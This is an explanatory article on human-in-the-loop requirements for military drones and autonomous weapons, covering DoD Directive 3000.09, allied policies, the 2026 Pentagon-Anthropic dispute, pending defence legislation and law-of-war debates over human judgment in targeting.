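# Human-in-the-loop requirements for military robots and unmanned vehicles

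## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a weapon may not use force until a person has decided that it should. Armed forces and governments apply it to drones, armed boats, ground robots, missiles that steer themselves, and guns that a computer can aim and fire. The term comes from control engineering, where a loop is a repeating cycle of sensing and acting. A person in the loop is a required step in that cycle, so the machine waits until the person acts.

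Officials, manufacturers and campaigners use "human in the loop" for several different arrangements. A person may look at a picture of the target just before the missile is launched, may have chosen the target hours earlier, or may have chosen only an area and a kind of target. Telling these arrangements apart requires some terms, which are easiest to introduce through the steps that lead to a strike.

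### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target nobody planned for into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This sequence, which airmen call the kill chain, is part of a longer targeting cycle whose earlier stages set the commander's guidance and determine which forces will be available. Suppose a drone with a camera and one small missile is circling over a road behind enemy lines when a truck comes into view.

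Finding the truck means noticing it. A crew member can watch the video, or software can scan it and draw a box around anything that moves. Fixing the truck means working out exactly where and what it is. The Air Force has three levels of identification: whether the truck is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is, then, where possible, what its driver intends. Software that compares the truck's shape with a library of vehicles can help identify the type. It is much harder to tell from an image whether the truck is carrying shells to a gun battery or flour to a village. Tracking means keeping the truck in view as it drives, which software can do alone as long as the camera can see it.

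The fourth step, which the Air Force confusingly names "target", is the decision. Someone has to check that hitting the truck still serves the commander's aims, that the location is accurate, and that the attack complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may shoot. Someone also has to choose the weapon and approve its use. The next step, engaging, is the firing itself. A person may press the button, or may approve the truck as a target and leave the exact moment to a computer, and the missile can then home in on its own. In the last step, assessment, the crew checks whether the strike destroyed the truck and recommends for or against a second one. In *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the US services, assessment also includes a check for unintended damage.

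The steps can overlap, and a fleeting target may leave only minutes for all of them. A machine can contribute to every step. Few people object to a computer keeping a camera pointed at a truck, but the argument about humans in the loop is mostly about the fourth step, which is who chooses the truck as a target.

### Two vocabularies

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort weapons by the part a person plays in selecting and engaging specific targets. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot engage a target until a person has selected or approved it. For example, a drone cannot fire on a truck until its crew approves the truck as a target. With a human *on the loop*, the drone can select the truck and fire by itself while a crew member watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the drone selects the truck and fires, and nobody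 can intervene in time.

Having a human "on the loop" is a weaker safeguard than it may sound. Scharre and Horowitz point out that against fast incoming missiles, the supervisor may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to stop the weapon before its next engagement.

The US military has its own terms. They come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy that the department first issued in 2012 and that specialists usually just call "the directive". It has three categories:

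- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one whose users intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous weapon system* can, once someone has activated it, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

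The two vocabularies line up roughly like this:

| Loop term | What the person does | Closest category in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects or approves the target before the weapon engages it | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop the weapon | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then cannot intervene in time | Autonomous, without supervision |

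The term "human in the loop" fits least well for missiles that nobody can call back. A pilot may fire a "fire and forget" missile toward an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The missile flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and attacks what it finds there. The Department of Defense counts this as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. Having a human in the loop therefore does not mean that anyone can stop the weapon after launch. A supervised autonomous gun, one row lower in the table, may be easier to switch off.

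The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. The operator only has to decide which individual targets or specific target groups to engage.

The Department of Defense defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks or one particular flotilla, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. Under this definition, an operator could send a semi-autonomous weapon after "the four trucks that left the depot at noon", but a weapon programmed to hit any truck of a given model on a given road would be autonomous.

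The distinction becomes less clear once targets start to move. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the drones then hit something unlawful, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be responsible.

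Experts disagree even about whether some decades-old weapons are autonomous. On the podcast episode *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, said that a missile that homes in on enemy radar is semi-autonomous because the pilot launches it at a radar the pilot believes is a legitimate target. But *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) lists anti-radar missiles among the old weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous. The disagreement seems to be over whether the pilot's belief about one radar counts as selecting it, since the missile will attack whichever radar its seeker picks up. The directive's wording leans toward Horowitz's view, at least where the crew has good reason to think that only one radar is there.

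### Driving, shooting and settings

All of these categories concern the use of force. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself can still have a human in the loop if a person approves every target. For this reason, Scharre and Horowitz argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. In a self-driving car, for example, a passenger still chooses the destination. Similarly, the US Air Force is building uncrewed jets that are meant to fly themselves alongside a crewed aircraft, whose pilot oversees any use of force.

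It also works the other way round. A warship can have a full crew at the helm and a gun on deck that selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. A land mine goes nowhere and has a very simple trigger, yet nobody approves the person or vehicle that sets it off. (The directive does not cover mines, nor does it cover unarmed vehicles, however well they drive themselves.)

Even when the only question is the use of force, the same weapon may or may not have a human in the loop, depending on how it is operated. The Altius 600 and 700 are drones from Anduril, an American defence company. Just Security describes them as able to recognise and track targets on their own and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises and can intervene. In the directive's terms,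 that is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Operated that way, it is a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop.

The only public evidence here is marketing and an interview, so it is uncertain how any particular unit runs its Altius drones. Still, the example shows that the category depends on how the military sets up the system and what it orders operators to do, so nobody can tell it from the airframe.

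Some scholars dislike definitions that depend on how a weapon is used. Lundgren and Wood imagine a missile-armed drone on a reconnaissance mission whose controllers spot the enemy and switch it to strike mode. They think it would be odd if the drone became an autonomous weapon only at that moment, and would rather say it was one all along. The directive combines both approaches, defining an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend. If a weapon has both modes and the military means to use both, it counts as autonomous when officials decide which designs need extra review.

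### Approving the shot, the target or the mission

The main confusion is that someone who promises to keep a human in the loop may mean any of three things.

1. **A person approves each shot.** This is what most listeners probably imagine: the crew sees the truck and says yes.
2. **A person chose the target earlier.** Air Force planners usually start on a day's air missions 72 to 96 hours ahead. A cruise missile can then fly for up to several hours toward a building that someone picked long before, and its controllers may have no live view of the place when it hits.
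3. **A person ordered the mission.** A commander sends out a weapon to attack a class of targets in some area, and nobody chooses the individual ones.

By the definitions above, the first two cases have a human in the loop and the third does not, but people often talk past each other about the third. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future uncrewed jet with authority to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone without a human approving each attack. He still sees human judgment in this, because a commander authorised the jet's use on that mission and is accountable for it. In that broad sense, a human is always responsible for the use of force, even if no human chooses the targets.

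Horowitz would therefore like the Pentagon to stop talking about loops. He says the directive deliberately omits the phrase "human in the loop". It instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which he thinks describes real weapons better, since no one supervises even ordinary guided missiles all the way to the target. He has a point about the missiles, but "judgment" is also a loose term. Somebody ordered nearly every weapon into use, so the term can apply to almost any of them without specifying what that person knew and chose. Critics of autonomous weapons have a rival standard, meaningful human control, which is meant to be stricter.

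Recent Pentagon statements leave unclear which decisions require a human in the loop. The US military revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the new text describes today's human-in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". The text also describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions "with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. A Pentagon official said the department makes sure that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That could mean that a human approves the strike on a single truck, or only the operation that includes the strike.

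### From homing torpedoes to drones

Weapons that steer themselves toward a target are about eighty years old. In the Second World War the German navy used a torpedo called the Zaunkönig, or Wren, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews first found a ship and fired at it, and the microphones corrected their aim. In 1945 the US Navy used a glide bomb that found ships by radar. According to CNAS (2021), an American think tank, heat-seeking air-to-air missiles followed in combat in 1958, laser-guided weapons in the Vietnam War and satellite-guided ones in the 1991 Gulf War. With most of these weapons a person picked the target, so in today's terms a human was in the loop.

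Ship defence was different because a captain may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-controlled Gatling gun, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to an automatic mode that selects and shoots at threats when there are too many for a person to handle. Larger air defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot have similar modes. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries in 2015 that had such supervised defences or were developing them, and Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries had autonomous weapons. The systems in the 2015 count protect occupied bases and vehicles by shooting at objects such as missiles and aircraft.

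Weapons that search for targets without human supervision have been much rarer. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that could search an area for ships, but retired it in the 1990s. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on enemy radars. A pilot's anti-radar missile attacks the same kind of target, but the people who launch a Harpy do not know which radar it will hit, so they are out of the loop.

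In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no other weapon of that kind in service. The war in Ukraine has since given both sides a strong reason to build them, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some Ukrainian drones can now finish the last kilometre of an attack alone if the link fails. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, pilots still selected the final targets on their screens, and software could then keep a drone on course if it lost the signal. Russia may have gone further. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, an attack drone Russian forces began using in February 2025, uses AI to find, select and attack targets where no radio signal can reach it, with no operator involved after launch.

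## What US and allied policy requires

US policy does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense's directive allows the armed forces to build and use weapons that select and attack targets without anyone approving the shot. The *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to what news reports often say. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any, though they have said it may have to if its competitors do.

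The directive instead sets a loose standard for human judgment and some firmer rules on testing and training, and it requires an extra review for certain autonomous weapons.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The directive requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Neither paragraph requires anyone to judge the particular target.

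The US government explained in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that no fixed level of human judgment is "appropriate" for every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. The research service adds that human judgment does not mean manual control, but people have to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

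In the truck example, a commander who knows that only army traffic uses the road at night might release a drone to destroy any truck it finds there between midnight and one o'clock. Nobody would approve each truck as a target, so no human would be in the loop. But the commander would have judged the place, the hour and the kind of target, and Pentagon reviewers could decide that this was an appropriate level of human judgment. They presumably would not reach the same conclusion about a midday attack if farmers used the road then.

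A flexible standard can cover both this drone and a warship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. A fixed rule strict enough for the drone would make the gun useless. But under a flexible standard, outsiders cannot easily tell when a weapon falls short. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and the directive gives no example of a level of judgment that would be too low.

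Testers must try out a weapon under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must be confident enough that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. If the commander allowed the drone one hour on one stretch of road and it found nothing, it could not go on to search the next valley by itself. Testers must also test changes made after the first round of operational testing, to check that they have not weakened the system's safety features.

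Operators must also be able to understand the controls. The interface must show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, give clear feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained in what the system can do and in using their own judgment about the use of force.

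These requirements still allow some risk that a weapon will hit the wrong target. The directive defines "failure" broadly, covering human error, jamming and decoys as well as software faults. But it defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly excludes never firing as a way to do this.

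### Which weapons need senior approval

A weapon could meet all these requirements without anyone approving a target. The main additional step for autonomous weapons is a review by three senior officials, which some weapons must pass twice.

Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must all approve it.

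The department included a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs this review. The questions come down to these:

1. **Will the military use the weapon only in a semi-autonomous way, or does an earlier senior approval already cover it?** A drone that always waits for its crew to choose the truck leaves the chart here.
2. **Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends a base with people on it, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers?** It may select only materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones. The Phalanx gun in its automatic mode fits this description.
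3. **Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel, again only against materiel?** An example would be a gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down incoming drones.
4. **Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?** A jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars by itself would probably qualify.

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the weapon goes through the department's ordinary procurement process. If every answer is no, the military may not develop or field it without the three officials' approval.

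These questions cover the directive's four exempted uses: semi-autonomous weapons, the defence of people, the defence of uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal force against equipment. A human on the loop is not enough for an exemption. The drone that hunts trucks would need senior approval even if a crew member watched it throughout and could stop it, because it is used for attack rather than defence.

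The armed services decide which of their own weapons the directive requires them to submit for review. Department guidance is supposed to make them document their reasons for considering a weapon exempt, before development and again before fielding. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on doubtful cases, but only when asked. An outsider would have trouble checking whether a service had classified a drone correctly, particularly if the exempt and non-exempt versions differed only in a software setting.

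The directive puts some limits on changing that setting later. Field commanders need the senior approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A weapon that has passed review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

In the review before development, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, that the way the weapon selects and attacks targets accounts for the risk to things that are not targets, and that there is a plan for testing it. Lawyers must have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a way to monitor it for changes in its data or surroundings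 that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete.

Much activity falls outside these two stages as defined. In a major programme, formal development starts only at a set procurement milestone, and in other programmes after a preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore do a lot of research on an autonomous weapon before anyone senior has to approve it. "Fielding" means operational use and does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

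In cases of urgent military need, any official involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only that review, so the general rules on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply. But the text sets no time limit on the waiver, and urgent cases are the ones in which a service is most likely to have cut its testing short.

Congress has responded by requiring the defence department to report to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must by law notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change. Another law requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires Congress to be notified of waivers. These laws give a few dozen legislators a chance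 to object, but they do not require the department to publish anything.

### How the 2023 edition loosened the rules on defence

The directive's first edition, in 2012, already included the standard of appropriate human judgment and the senior review. It exempted supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles from that review, except for "selecting humans as targets". In 2023 the department replaced that exception with the limit to materiel targets.

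The two wordings usually lead to the same result. A sentry gun that fires by itself at approaching soldiers satisfies neither. The newer wording is clearer about crewed aircraft and armoured vehicles, which are equipment with people inside. Under the old wording, a lawyer could have asked whether a weapon that selects a tank is also selecting its crew.

The 2012 wording did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, though some commentators read it as a ban. In both editions, the senior officials review any weapon that falls outside the exemption and may approve it.

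Other changes to the exemptions seem more significant. The 2023 edition covers "networked" defence, in which the weapon protecting a base may be somewhere else. It also adds the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The earlier exemption was easy to justify because a crew who cannot react in time may die. When an empty boat is under attack, the military gives up some human involvement to protect equipment, although allowing only materiel targets reduces what can go wrong. The department also dropped a 2012 sentence on what weapons aboard unmanned vehicles must do when they lose communications.

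The 2023 edition also added a requirement that weapons using AI comply with the AI ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. The working group now supports reviewers.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

America's allies have chosen different words, but none of the three formulas below obliges a person to approve each target.

Britain comes closest to promising to keep humans involved. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and opposes weapons that operate without it. It has also said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

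How much this rules out depends on what counts as human involvement and what counts as fully autonomous. Under the 2022 policy, involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on it in advance. The ministry argued that requiring real-time supervision could needlessly hamper, for example, the defence of a ship against hypersonic missiles. British military doctrine from 2017 described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent, a far more demanding test than the Pentagon's. By the British standard, the Harpy, which attacks whatever enemy radar it finds, would hardly count as autonomous. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

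NATO agreed six principles for the use of AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the mitigation of bias. They require people to use AI with appropriate judgment and care, to keep human responsibility clear, and to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this is close to the Pentagon's own AI principles from 2020. NATO's principles apply to military AI in general, including software unrelated to weapons, and members are left to put them into practice. An ally could comply with a weapon in any of the three loop categories, although the requirement to be able to switch off a system is hard to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can contact.

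Australia has described its approach as a "system of control". In a 2019 paper for the treaty talks, its government argued that a state controls a weapon through measures taken throughout the weapon's life, from design, testing and legal review to training, rules of engagement and the procedures for choosing targets. This is a fair description of how armed forces control an ordinary cruise missile. The weakness of this approach is that the people responsible for one measure can rely too much on the others. Reviewers may approve a drone with a mediocre target recogniser because they assume commanders will use it only on empty roads, and a commander may then send it to a busy road because it passed legal review.

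### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to hold the US military to stricter limits. The company supplied the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used its tools in operations against Iran, NDTV reported. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until late February to agree, and it declined.

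Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. But he thought autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable.

Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but objected to a supplier deciding the matter. They said that the law, elected leaders and the chain of command should determine how the military uses a tool it has bought, and that commanders cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might refuse to support it.

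Both sides said they did not want such weapons now, but they could not agree, partly because of the directive. "Any lawful purpose" would include an autonomous weapon that the three senior officials had approved, or one for which the deputy secretary had waived the review. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own authority, as long as it tells Congress. Anthropic was therefore asking for a limit that US policy does not contain.

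OpenAI, a rival, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, and its terms show how much the wording matters. The wording it published bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the directive requires appropriate judgment and does not specify the form of control, so it is hard to think of an attack that this clause would prevent.

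The Pentagon had a reasonable objection to suppliers setting their own limits, because the rules for using force would then vary with the software and voters would have no say in them. But Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, and manufacturers of other equipment routinely refuse to certify products for uses they think are unsafe.

After the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted the company a preliminary injunction. In April a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a parallel challenge by Anthropic, refused to suspend the supply-chain designation while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned temporary relief, and neither settled whether the government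 had acted lawfully.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely see the contract clause as a response to the legal battle with Anthropic. Suppliers now have less power to insist on keeping a human in the loop, whatever the courts decide.

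### New doctrine and an order to rewrite the directive

Two months before that memorandum, the military revised its targeting doctrine for the first time since September 2024. The passage about AI that initiates actions while humans monitor comes from a new chapter on the future. According to NDTV, the doctrine also states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

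That is a forecast, and the same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting concludes that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine does not override the directive, so a commander who wanted a completely autonomous weapon would still need one that had passed the directive's review or fallen under an exemption.

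The Pentagon responded to the story by saying that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automatic defences such as the Phalanx.

The June memorandum also gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but no news outlet appears to have reported a new edition by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publicity, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If it did issue one, the defence committees should have been notified within 30 days.

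The memorandum hints at what the update would contain. The president wants "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed, which a person on the loop could do. It does not mention humans in the loop or appropriate levels of human judgment, though it criticises America's competitors for disregarding "appropriate human oversight". An update could comply without changing the judgment standard.

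### The defence bill

Congress may put the standard into law, which would make it much harder for a defence secretary to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation act, finished in June 2026, includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association traces most of the text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text also draws on Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026), whose stated purpose is to establish requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

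The draft repeats the directive's phrase. As Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it, the military could not use AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". On its own, that would turn a vague policy into a vague law. But the committee then listed what weapons must have:

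- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough data for the people in control to monitor the weapon
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

These go further than the directive, which requires operator supervision only for some exemptions. Read strictly, they would require a human on the loop for every autonomous weapon. A drone that hunts for targets while its radio is jammed could hardly comply, unless the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that a weapon with a jammed radio still "allows for" supervision.

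The draft would also write the senior review into law and create a central repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that weapons function as expected under realistic conditions, which might be difficult because the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary also mentions an assessment of whether AI is eroding skills that military personnel need.

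The House of Representatives passed its own version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House version contains a separate mandate to update the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. In early December the two chambers were still negotiating a joint text. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the talks as in their final stretch, with party leaders reportedly considering whether to attach the bill to a government funding measure. The final bill could still omit the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons.

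### A new command, and how well the rules work

While Congress negotiated, the Pentagon was reorganising to acquire far more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. The last new combatant command was Space Command in 2019, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November with the schedule, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials are to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October.

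Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. The Senate committee's draft would permit one, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in the defence bill is uncertain. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.

The 2023 directive applies to combatant commands, so the new Autonomous Warfare Command would have to follow it. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons that allow human judgment and for submitting them to senior review. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has to develop and buy equipment, so an updated directive would need to give it the same duties.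 The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, covers scalable, cost-effective unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention human judgment.

Hegseth has also been shortening other reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may fire. But many counter-drone guns would be supervised weapons defending bases or vehicles against materiel, which the directive already exempts from senior review. For those guns,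 the ordinary legal and safety reviews are most of the approval process, so speeding them up matters more than it would for a weapon that also needed approval from three senior officials.

There is little public evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance. On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, six guidelines from a 2021 memo on topics such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* summarises the findings. The auditors surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different weapon or tool that uses AI for tasks such as identifying targets. The department has more than 300 AI projects.

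Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Still, four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment, which may reflect well on them, since teams that look for risks usually find some.

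Ten projects out of 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for human control, because the directive calls for a monitoring regime before senior officials let a reviewed weapon into service. The tenets carry less force than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said the department has signalled that people should implement them, but they are not a formal instruction.

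The Pentagon also has few people to teach project teams about responsible AI. The division that does this had permission to hire 10 staff in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The department agreed with the auditors' recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify the responsibilities of the office in charge, but had done neither by 22 October. In a speech in January, Hegseth had argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

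## Why a person is required, and the treaty talks

Armies have practical reasons to keep a person involved when a weapon fires, such as the risk of hitting their own troops. The arguments for making this a legal duty are mostly legal and moral.

### Legal judgments about a target

Three rules of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids attacks that attackers expect to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage they expect to gain. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules.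 The United States never ratified it but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding on all states.

If the drone's camera shows the truck parked next to a clinic, someone applying the rules has to know whether the truck carries shells or flour, how many people are in the clinic, and how much it matters if one gun battery runs short of shells tonight. The value of the shells depends on the commander's plan, and there is no formula for weighing it against harm to the patients.

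Some lawyers hold that only a person can make such judgments. They argue that software matches what its sensors detect with stored or learned patterns, but the legal status of a truck depends on facts that may not show up in an image. They also argue that the law binds people, because the 1977 protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine cannot be one of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, likewise argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people must comply with the law, however sophisticated the weapon. An earlier version of the paper (ICRC, 2025) described a legal requirement for "context-specific human assessments".

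Better software would weaken the argument about ability, but the law would still bind people. Their legal duty does not determine when they must make the judgment. An artillery officer who shells a crossroads decides before firing and may not see the impact, and nobody thinks that alone makes the attack unlawful.

Other lawyers read the same rules as a standard that attackers may meet by any means. No article of the protocol mentions human approval of each target. If the drone sent to destroy any truck on a road that only army traffic uses at night hits only army trucks, it is hard to name a rule that anyone broke. If the drone could tell army trucks from civilian ones better than a tired soldier, the duty of precaution might even favour using the drone.

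The law considers an attacker's expectations as well as the results of the attack. Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so an attack that kills civilians can be lawful and one that kills nobody can be unlawful. A court that applies the rule has to examine somebody's expectations, which means somebody must have formed them. Both camps therefore need a human judgment at some point, but they disagree about how specific it must be and how long before the strike someone may make it.

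The answer may depend on the target. The law treats some objects, such as tanks, warships and missiles, as military by nature, and others as military only because of how they are being used. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. A commander's judgment about a tank would probably still be right an hour later, but a judgment about a bus or the truck can go out of date within minutes.

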